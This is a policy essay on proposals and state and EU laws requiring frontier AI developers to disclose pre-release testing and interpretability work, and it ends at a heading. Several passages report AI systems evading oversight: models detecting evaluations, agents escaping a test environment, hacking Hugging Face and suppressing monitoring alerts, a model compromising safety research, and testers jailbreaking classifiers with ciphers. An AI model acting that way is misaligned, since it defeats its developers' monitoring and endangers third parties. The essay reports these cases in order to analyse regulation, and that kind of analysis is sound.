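# Requiring frontier AI developers to disclose pre-release testing and their use of interpretability

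## The proposal and the terms it uses

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They test their models before release, for instance to find out whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Until recently, each company decided how much of this testing to disclose. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI companies be legally required to disclose their safety and security practices, "including how they're using interpretability to test models before release". Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Amodei argued that disclosure would let companies learn from each other and would show which of them act more responsibly. He expected this to create a "race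 to the top", in which companies improve their safety practices because others can compare them.

Amodei did not want governments to make interpretability tests compulsory yet, because the practice is so young that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A duty to disclose seems to avoid this problem, because lawmakers need not know what a good test looks like. They only have to make the company describe the test it ran, and a company that ran none can comply by saying so. The practices he wanted disclosed include both a company's policy on severe risks and the "execution" of that policy, meaning what the company did with a particular model. A disclosure law could add most on execution, because anyone can read a policy that is already on a website, but it is much harder to see what happened inside the company before a release.

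The essay pairs this rule with more interpretability research and with export controls on chips to China, all to gain time. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, while interpretability might need five to ten years to become a reliable way to diagnose a model's problems. He also had a stake in the matter, because Anthropic had made interpretability central to its work from the start and, he wrote, would try to turn it into a commercial advantage. A comparison that gives credit for interpretability would probably favor Anthropic. This is a reason to ask whether such a comparison would measure responsibility or just one company's research priorities, though it doesn't count against the rule itself.

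### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then "pre-train" a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They typically alternate between this training and tests until the model meets their specifications. They then combine the model with filters, tools and an interface, release the product, and keep monitoring and updating it.

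Pre-release testing covers any examination of a model's abilities, behaviour, internals or safeguards before outsiders can use the model, so it does not happen at a single moment. The company's own staff may have been using the model for some time before release, and Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies run only internally.

Most of the testers work for the developer. Others are contractors or outside experts brought in by the developer, and some work for governments. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government told Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to let its new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools or repeated attempts. If they make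 too little effort, a dangerous model can appear harmless.

Developers disclose most of this information in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025, and describe "if-then commitments" as a key part of them. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that they provide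 for tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

The frameworks are similar in outline but set their thresholds differently. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic used a series of "AI Safety Levels" and had not yet defined the upper ones. xAI set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. Two models that both stayed below their developers' thresholds are therefore not necessarily equally safe.

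A system card (some companies call it a "model card") is the document a developer publishes with an individual model to report its tests, results and safeguards. Since a framework contains promises about a developer's models in general, most of what Amodei calls execution would have to appear in system cards or similar documents.

The tests are either black-box or white-box. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Testers ask questions, set tasks, or try to trick the model into misbehaving, which is known as red-teaming. A white-box test reads or changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input) or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). White-box testing includes more than interpretability. For example, retraining a model to stop it refusing requests changes its weights but doesn't explain how it works.

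### What interpretability is for

Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI models are grown more than they are built, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. The result is billions of numbers with no obvious meaning, and interpretability researchers look for structure in them. Most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, but a technique called the sparse autoencoder finds combinations of neurons, called features, that each match one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can strengthen a feature and watch what happens. When they turned up the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. They can also trace how features combine. When someone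 asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

A developer might want this because a model could behave well only under test, where it would look the same as an honest model. Amodei writes that looking for deceit by questioning a model is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but shouldn't be relied on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Interpretability offers another kind of evidence, which Amodei compares to an MRI scan and, in a footnote, to the hidden test set of machine learning, the data that developers hold back from training to measure performance fairly. The second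 comparison implies that a developer spoils the check if it trains a model on its interpretability results or consults them too often while adjusting the training. Amodei's evidence that the tools help is modest. One team at Anthropic deliberately put a flaw into a model, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but the teams knew there was something to find. In April 2025, Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which implies that it did not yet do so.

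### The argument, premise by premise

Amodei makes the case for disclosure in a single sentence. To get from a disclosure rule to a race to the top, at least five things have to be true:

1. Governments can make developers report truthfully.
2. The reports contain enough detail for an outsider to judge the tests.
3. A developer's use of interpretability is evidence about the safety of its models.
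4. Differences between reports correspond to differences in how responsibly developers behave.
5. Developers improve their practices when those differences are visible.

Truthful reporting requires candour as well as the absence of lies. Candour here means the share of its findings that a developer reports. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent from the energy industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly treated climate projections as uncertain or speculative. AI developers are in a similar position because they see their own test results first and outsiders may never see them.

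Bommasani and colleagues list what a reader would need to know about a test by outsiders: how long the testers had access to the model, how deep that access was, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish. They warn that without this information, people may take the mere existence of an evaluation as an assurance of safety.

Whether a developer's use of interpretability is evidence of safety depends on what the developer did and how well the method works. Anthropic gave a reason for doubt in 2023, two years before the essay, when it wrote in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability. Two developers could both report that they had "used interpretability" even if their work differed greatly in depth.

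The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which seems the least secure. Responsibility here is close to safety effort, meaning the resources and care a developer puts into finding and reducing its models' risks. This differs from how safe the models are and from how good the report looks. A developer that searches hard will find more problems, and if it reports them candidly, its system card will look worse than that of a rival that barely searched. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo that takes up Amodei's idea, concedes part of this, saying that disclosure could help but "might not be enough to devise a 'ranking' of interpretability efforts". The memo proposes starting work on standard metrics, possibly at the US standards agency NIST, but grants that this may be premature.

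The last premise holds only if an audience (customers, staff, investors, regulators) reads the reports and acts on them. It can also hold while the premise about responsibility fails, which would be the worst combination. Developers would then compete over whatever outsiders can see, and the easiest way to get ahead would be to write a better system card.

The other benefit that Amodei claims, that companies would learn from each other, requires much less of the disclosures. If one developer describes a test accurately and in enough detail, another can copy it, even if no one can tell which of the two is more responsible. The British government had already given this reason in 2023, when it asked developers to publish their safety policies partly to enable the sharing of safety practices (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*). For commercial reasons, companies often prefer to withhold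 the details that would be most useful to a competitor. Still, learning could justify a disclosure rule even if ranking the companies turned out to be impossible.

### Earlier promises, and the California Report

By April 2025 the large developers had promised, without legal force, much of what Amodei wanted a law to require. In July 2023 seven companies accepted commitments brokered by the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to have internal and external testers red-team their models and to publish a report on every significant new release, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The promises about particular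 models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitments included interpretability only as a subject for research, and companies did not promise to use it on a model before release or to report having done so. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

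In its comment of the same year, Anthropic said the government should compel companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public if that would expose confidential information. It also wanted external red-teaming to be mandatory before the release of advanced systems. It considered an interpretability mandate premature because no developer could comply with one, a position Amodei later repeated. The 2025 essay is milder in that it keeps disclosure but drops mandatory external red-teaming.

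In May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu.ai from China. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promised to be public about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In practice, each company decided for itself whether these exceptions applied. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled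 earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is a strong argument for replacing promises with a law.

After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published a draft in March 2025. Anthropic welcomed it within the week, calling transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" measure that could draw companies into "positive-sum competitions with one another". Amodei's essay, published a month later, refers to this response.

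The final version, which Bommasani and colleagues completed in June, contains a fuller case for disclosure than the essay does. It starts with how little developers disclosed. The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they make public, gave them an average of 47 per cent for information about risks and 31 per cent for information about how they reduce those risks. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosing more should cost companies little, since they already produce much of the information for their own use and lose little by publishing what competitors already know. They say disclosure should often go to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. To address the objection that a government may pursue transparency in place of real change ("transparency washing"),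 they recommend publishing to clear standards and planning in advance how people will use the information.

Bommasani and colleagues also use the phrase "race to the top". Amodei expects the race to follow from disclosure, but they expect it to follow only if third parties verify what companies disclose, because otherwise a company's departure from good practice would not become apparent. They write that transparency alone is often insufficient for accountability, and their motto is "trust but verify". Anthropic cited that approach when it endorsed SB 53, the California bill that made disclosure of safety frameworks a legal duty.

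## What the laws require developers to disclose

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and became the model for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which was enacted in July 2026. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice under which they report to the European Commission on each of their most capable models.

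How much an outsider can learn from a transparency rule depends on what the developer must disclose, whom it must tell and when, what it may leave out, and what the authorities can do if it stays silent or lies. The developer might have to disclose its policy, what it did with a particular model, or what it found. Transparency rules can differ a lot on these points. For example, a confidential summary sent to a regulator may inform policy but can't help a customer choose between two companies.

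Disclosure differs from auditing, in which someone outside the company examines its records and forms their own view. It also differs from licensing, which lets a government refuse permission for a release. The New York and Illinois laws resemble licensing in form, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model seems dangerous. Disclosure also differs from releasing a model's weights, which lets outsiders run their own white-box tests but does not show them which tests the developer ran.

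### California's two tiers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. For companies below the revenue line, the report need only contain:

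- the company's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

None of this concerns testing. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil their safety framework. (The explainer Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* attributes the risk summaries to all frontier developers, but the statute limits them to large ones.)

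So a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money but has little revenue can release it without publishing any test results. It still has to report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute's fines apply only to large developers.

Large developers must also publish their safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties and the security of its model weights. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Amodei describes the framework as covering policy and the transparency report as covering execution.

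Both documents concern only "catastrophic risk", which is limited to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer that used interpretability to find out why its model flatters users would not have to report that work.

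Earlier versions of both states' laws required developers to disclose more. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), some versions of California's bill required large developers to describe "in specific detail" the procedures they use to test for catastrophic risk, and one would also have made them hire independent auditors from 2030. Lawmakers dropped both requirements. In New York, the original RAISE Act required a safety protocol that detailed the company's testing procedures, but the amended act replaced it with a framework copied from California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). These cuts matter for Amodei's proposal because a company required to describe its testing procedures would find it hard to avoid explaining how it uses interpretability, or admitting that it doesn't.

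### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes to it with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The current text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including the short list for smaller developers. One difference is that a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, though that phrase does not apply to the summaries of test results.

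New York's act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's law gives no agency comparable power over the contents of the transparency report. This difference is less conspicuous but could matter more, because the New York office could try to require developers to describe their interpretability work without returning to the legislature. The extent of its power is unclear, however, and a company might well challenge such a rule.

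Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The text of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again follows California but adds yearly independent audits from 2028. It also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. The transparency report becomes compulsory in January 2027 and must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. This gap may hardly matter in practice, since California already requires a framework.

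| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | July 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| What a large developer reports on each model | Summaries of risk assessments, results, outsiders' role and other steps under its framework | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Model Report on how it assessed and reduced systemic risks |
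| Main reader | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | Release of the model | Release of the model | Release of the model | Before the model enters the EU market |
| What it may leave out | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety, with a reason for each redaction | Same | Same | Sensitive details, in any public summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
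| Interpretability | Absent | Absent, but the office may add reporting duties | Absent | No fixed duty; the "state of the art" principle could cover it |

### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. The Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

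Under the chapter, a developer that has signed the Code sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the EU market. The report explains how the company assessed the model's risks and what it did about them. The public may get a summarised version, but the report is mainly for officials. Amodei's race to the top depends on customers, employees and rival companies seeing which developers do better, so this arrangement serves his purpose less well than California's, even if officials learn more from it.

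According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request information, gain access to models and order recalls, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By contrast, SB 53 sets up no routine procedure for officials to ask for more detail when they find a transparency report too vague.

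### Where interpretability fits

None of the three state laws mentions interpretability, but they don't prescribe any other testing method either. The subject therefore comes up only if the developer raises it, most likely in its own framework.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks and explain changes to them lets outsiders see when a company retreats from a commitment, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to make one. Suppose one large developer writes into its framework that it will search each new model's internal features for signs of deception before release. A second does the same work but leaves it out of its framework. The first has to summarise what it did to keep its commitment. If it skips the search because a release is running late, it has broken its own framework and California can fine it up to $1 million. If it withdraws the commitment, it has to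 publish the change and justify it. The second developer never owes the public an explanation.

A developer that does no interpretability work can comply with each of the state laws without saying so. Amodei's proposal would have required it to disclose that. The closest thing to an implied duty in the laws is the requirement that frameworks describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most frontier developers inspected their models' internals before release, a company would find it harder to justify leaving the subject out. For now, it could plausibly argue that no consensus exists.

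All three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim is therefore riskier than silence. But a company that spent one afternoon looking at a few features could probably write that it "used interpretability" without breaking the law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) comes somewhat closer. Companies that sign it accept the principle that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If the AI Office came to regard an interpretability test as state of the art, a company that didn't run it might have to defend its choice. That principle alone wouldn't oblige the company to announce that it has no interpretability programme.

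### A one-paragraph report

A large developer's transparency report might cover safety in a single paragraph: "We assessed the model for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. An outside organisation took part in the biological assessment. We applied the safeguards our framework prescribes."

This probably complies with SB 53. The statute asks for "summaries" and sets no minimum length or level of detail. It encourages developers to match industry best practice but expressly doesn't require it. The Attorney General could argue that a summary has to convey something about what it summarises, but the text offers little support for that argument. New York's requirement of detail wouldn't help, because it applies to the framework, and putting the paragraph into a machine-readable format for Illinois would add no information.

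A reader learns which risks the company says it considered, what it concluded, and that an outsider had some part in one assessment. If the outside organisation never received the model, the state can prosecute the company for a specific false statement. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, and they can contradict a definite claim more easily than a vague one.

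But the reader learns almost nothing about the quality of the testing. One company could give the model a single attempt at each task, another could give it a hundred attempts and better tools, and both could publish the same paragraph. Readers also wouldn't learn how close the model came to a threshold, which version the testers examined, or how long the outside testers had access and on what terms. The laws therefore let developers choose whether to satisfy the second premise of Amodei's argument, that reports contain enough detail for an outsider to judge the tests.

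A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing. But a developer writing a summary can leave a detail out without redacting anything, and then it doesn't have to explain the omission.

### Enforcement so far

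Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The fines are also small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer only just large enough to be liable.

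California's most prominent action against a frontier developer in the law's first year concerned testing but, as far as press reports show, relied on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July in which its models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The state makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). It wants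 court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case is nonetheless partly about disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). According to the same article, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports,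 and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified.

SB 53 might have revealed little about the attack even if OpenAI had complied fully. The law requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, but the attack happened during testing, and CBS News reports that one of the two models involved was never released to the public. The duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state might not have applied either. It covers bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. As far as press reports show, the attack injured nobody, so whether the duty applied would probably depend on how one interprets the deception provision.

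Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint, the company told Bonta's office about more than 80 cases in which agents had slipped out of its control during testing. The Associated Press writes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts. If the allegations are true, the state has good reason to use this material. But other developers will notice that a company's account of its failures can end up in a lawsuit, and their lawyers may advise them to write less. The count also doesn't show that OpenAI is more careless than a rival whose count is unknown outside the company.

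### Disclosure as evidence for policy

Even if disclosures aren't used to compare companies, they should give governments evidence on which to base later rules. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 should ease this dilemma by having companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

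This purpose requires less disclosure than Amodei's. Officials can learn from a set of reports that several models are approaching the same dangerous capability without knowing which company behaves most responsibly. Some of California's reporting follows this approach. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the incident reports, must publish a yearly report on them that contains only anonymised and aggregated information. That may be useful to legislators, but customers can't use it to compare developers.

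A lawmaker deciding whether to require a certain test needs to know how companies ran it and what it missed, and the one-paragraph report provides neither. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how much detail the frameworks must include, which companies to cover, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They also think the state will need more capacity for evaluation. They see SB 53 as a first step, which seems fair, since the law so far requires large developers to report but leaves much of the content to them.

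Some of the people involved in the report now work for organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. The moves are varied enough that they don't suggest an obvious slant.

### Objections and replies

The main objections to disclosure concern trade secrets, attackers, cost and conflicting rules. Trade secrets are a particular problem for interpretability, because even Anthropic, which wants these disclosures, hopes to profit from its interpretability work and so has a reason to withhold the useful parts. A report on a biological test that listed the questions a model answered, or the method that got past its safeguards, could help attackers repeat the misuse.

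The laws address both worries by allowing redaction and, for the most sensitive material, confidential filing. For instance, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, and the public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. These provisions are a good response to the objections and make the laws easier to defend, but each concession to secrecy also makes the laws less able to create the race to the top that Amodei wanted. That race depends on information that competitors and customers can see, though information that only officials see can still support policy and enforcement.

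Cost is a weaker objection, at least against the laws as they stand. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics of SB 53 argued its requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. But the threshold of 10^26 operations excludes almost all developers, the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a company can put the required information in a system card that it would have published anyway. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the law. The objection would be stronger against a duty to describe tests in detail, which would cost more because staff would have to write up work that they now record only for themselves.

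Conflicting state rules are less of a worry now than they were in 2025. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed defined the covered companies differently from California's law, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. New York then switched to California's text and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed the same template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an emerging common model for state regulation.

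Some differences remain. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere, and one system card can satisfy all three states. But the states achieved this consistency partly by requiring less than New York's original act, which covered the testing procedures that an outsider would most want to read.

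### What a federal law could change

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning that Congress has overridden state rules on the subject. Where federal law leaves state law in place, developers can follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the state's Office of Emergency Services designates it as equivalent or stricter. California would still require a framework and a transparency report. Illinois allows federal rules to replace more of its law, but under stricter conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal requirements must be substantially equivalent or stricter on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits.

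In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still working through the questions California had begun to answer, and hoped that the state's experience would inform national policy. A federal copy of SB 53 would at least bind large developers throughout the country. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes such a copy because it would lack verification, and quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". The effect of a federal law would depend heavily on whether it pre-empted state laws. If Congress adopted California's text and barred the states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits, and New York's new office could lose the power to ask developers for more than a summary.

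## What counts as a pre-release test, and what a report must say about it

The state laws let large developers decide how much to write about their tests. How much detail a reader needs depends on the kind of test. Developers examine at least four things before a release: what a model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much it helps the people who use it. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For instance, a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still know how to make one, and someone may later find a way past the refusals.

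### Four kinds of test

An ability test, usually called a dangerous-capability evaluation, measures whether a model can do things that would be dangerous if misused. In the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model has to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave an early version of this test to its model o3 in 2025, as multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI's report mentioned the format it used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format, so readers couldn't easily tell that the tie might only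 mean the questions had become too easy.

A tendency test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it could do otherwise. Developers automate much of this testing in behavioural audits, where one AI model typically plays the user and another grades the transcripts. Outsiders also run tendency tests. The British government's AI institute found that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to evaluate its own behaviour. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Anthropic printed this finding in its system card. The ratio means little without the underlying rates, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000 is a different problem from a rise from 5 per cent to 35 per cent.

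In a safeguard test, or red-teaming, people attack the model's protections. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The testers got past them with ciphers and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a safeguard across many requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a benefit of giving outsiders access. A long list of successful attacks may therefore mean that the safeguards were weak or that the attackers had unusually good access, and readers need to know which.

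An uplift trial compares what people achieve with the model and without it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic biological scenarios. Every plan had critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible plans. Because such trials take a long time, Anthropic ran this one on an earlier snapshot of the model, with its safeguards removed. It argued from automated tests that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model. That seems reasonable, but readers have to trust Anthropic's comparison.

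A reader needs roughly the same seven facts to judge any of these results, though they take a different form for each kind of test.

| | Ability | Tendency | Safeguards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which snapshot, and how it differs from the final model | Same, since late training can change behaviour | Version of the filters as well as the model | Often an earlier snapshot, with evidence that it is comparable |
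| Safeguards on or off | Off, to find the ceiling | As users will meet them | On | Off for the worst case, on for the realistic one |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, number of attempts | Realism of the scenarios, signs that the model noticed the test | Attackers' skill, time and access | Participants' practice with the model |
| Sample size | Questions and runs | Distinct scenarios and runs | Attackers and hours | People in each group |
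| Scoring rule | Answer format, treatment of cheating and refusals | What counts as misconduct, and who grades it | What counts as a successful attack | Who grades the work, and whether they know the group |
| Human baseline | Experts and novices on the same questions | Often none, so earlier models serve instead | Often none, so earlier filters serve instead | The group without the model |
| Threshold set beforehand | Score that would rule danger in or out | Highest acceptable failure rate | Effort an attack must require | Size of effect that would trigger action |

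### The STREAM standard

Most of these items appear in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a model report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The criteria cover the threat a test is meant to help assess, how the testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results.

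The criterion on thresholds does the most to stop a developer from explaining away a bad result. For full credit, the report must state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can always set it slightly higher than that score. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary developer that registers a threshold of 60 per cent in advance, the score science undergraduates get on its test. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, because the multiple-choice test is much easier than the real thing. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for further tests.

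The standard also addresses the objection that details could help attackers. A developer can leave out sensitive material without losing credit if it gives the material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for it in the report.

STREAM covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to carry over to red-teaming and uplift trials but don't consider them sufficient there. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test, though readers could then at least see that the test was bad.

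### How elicitation changes a score

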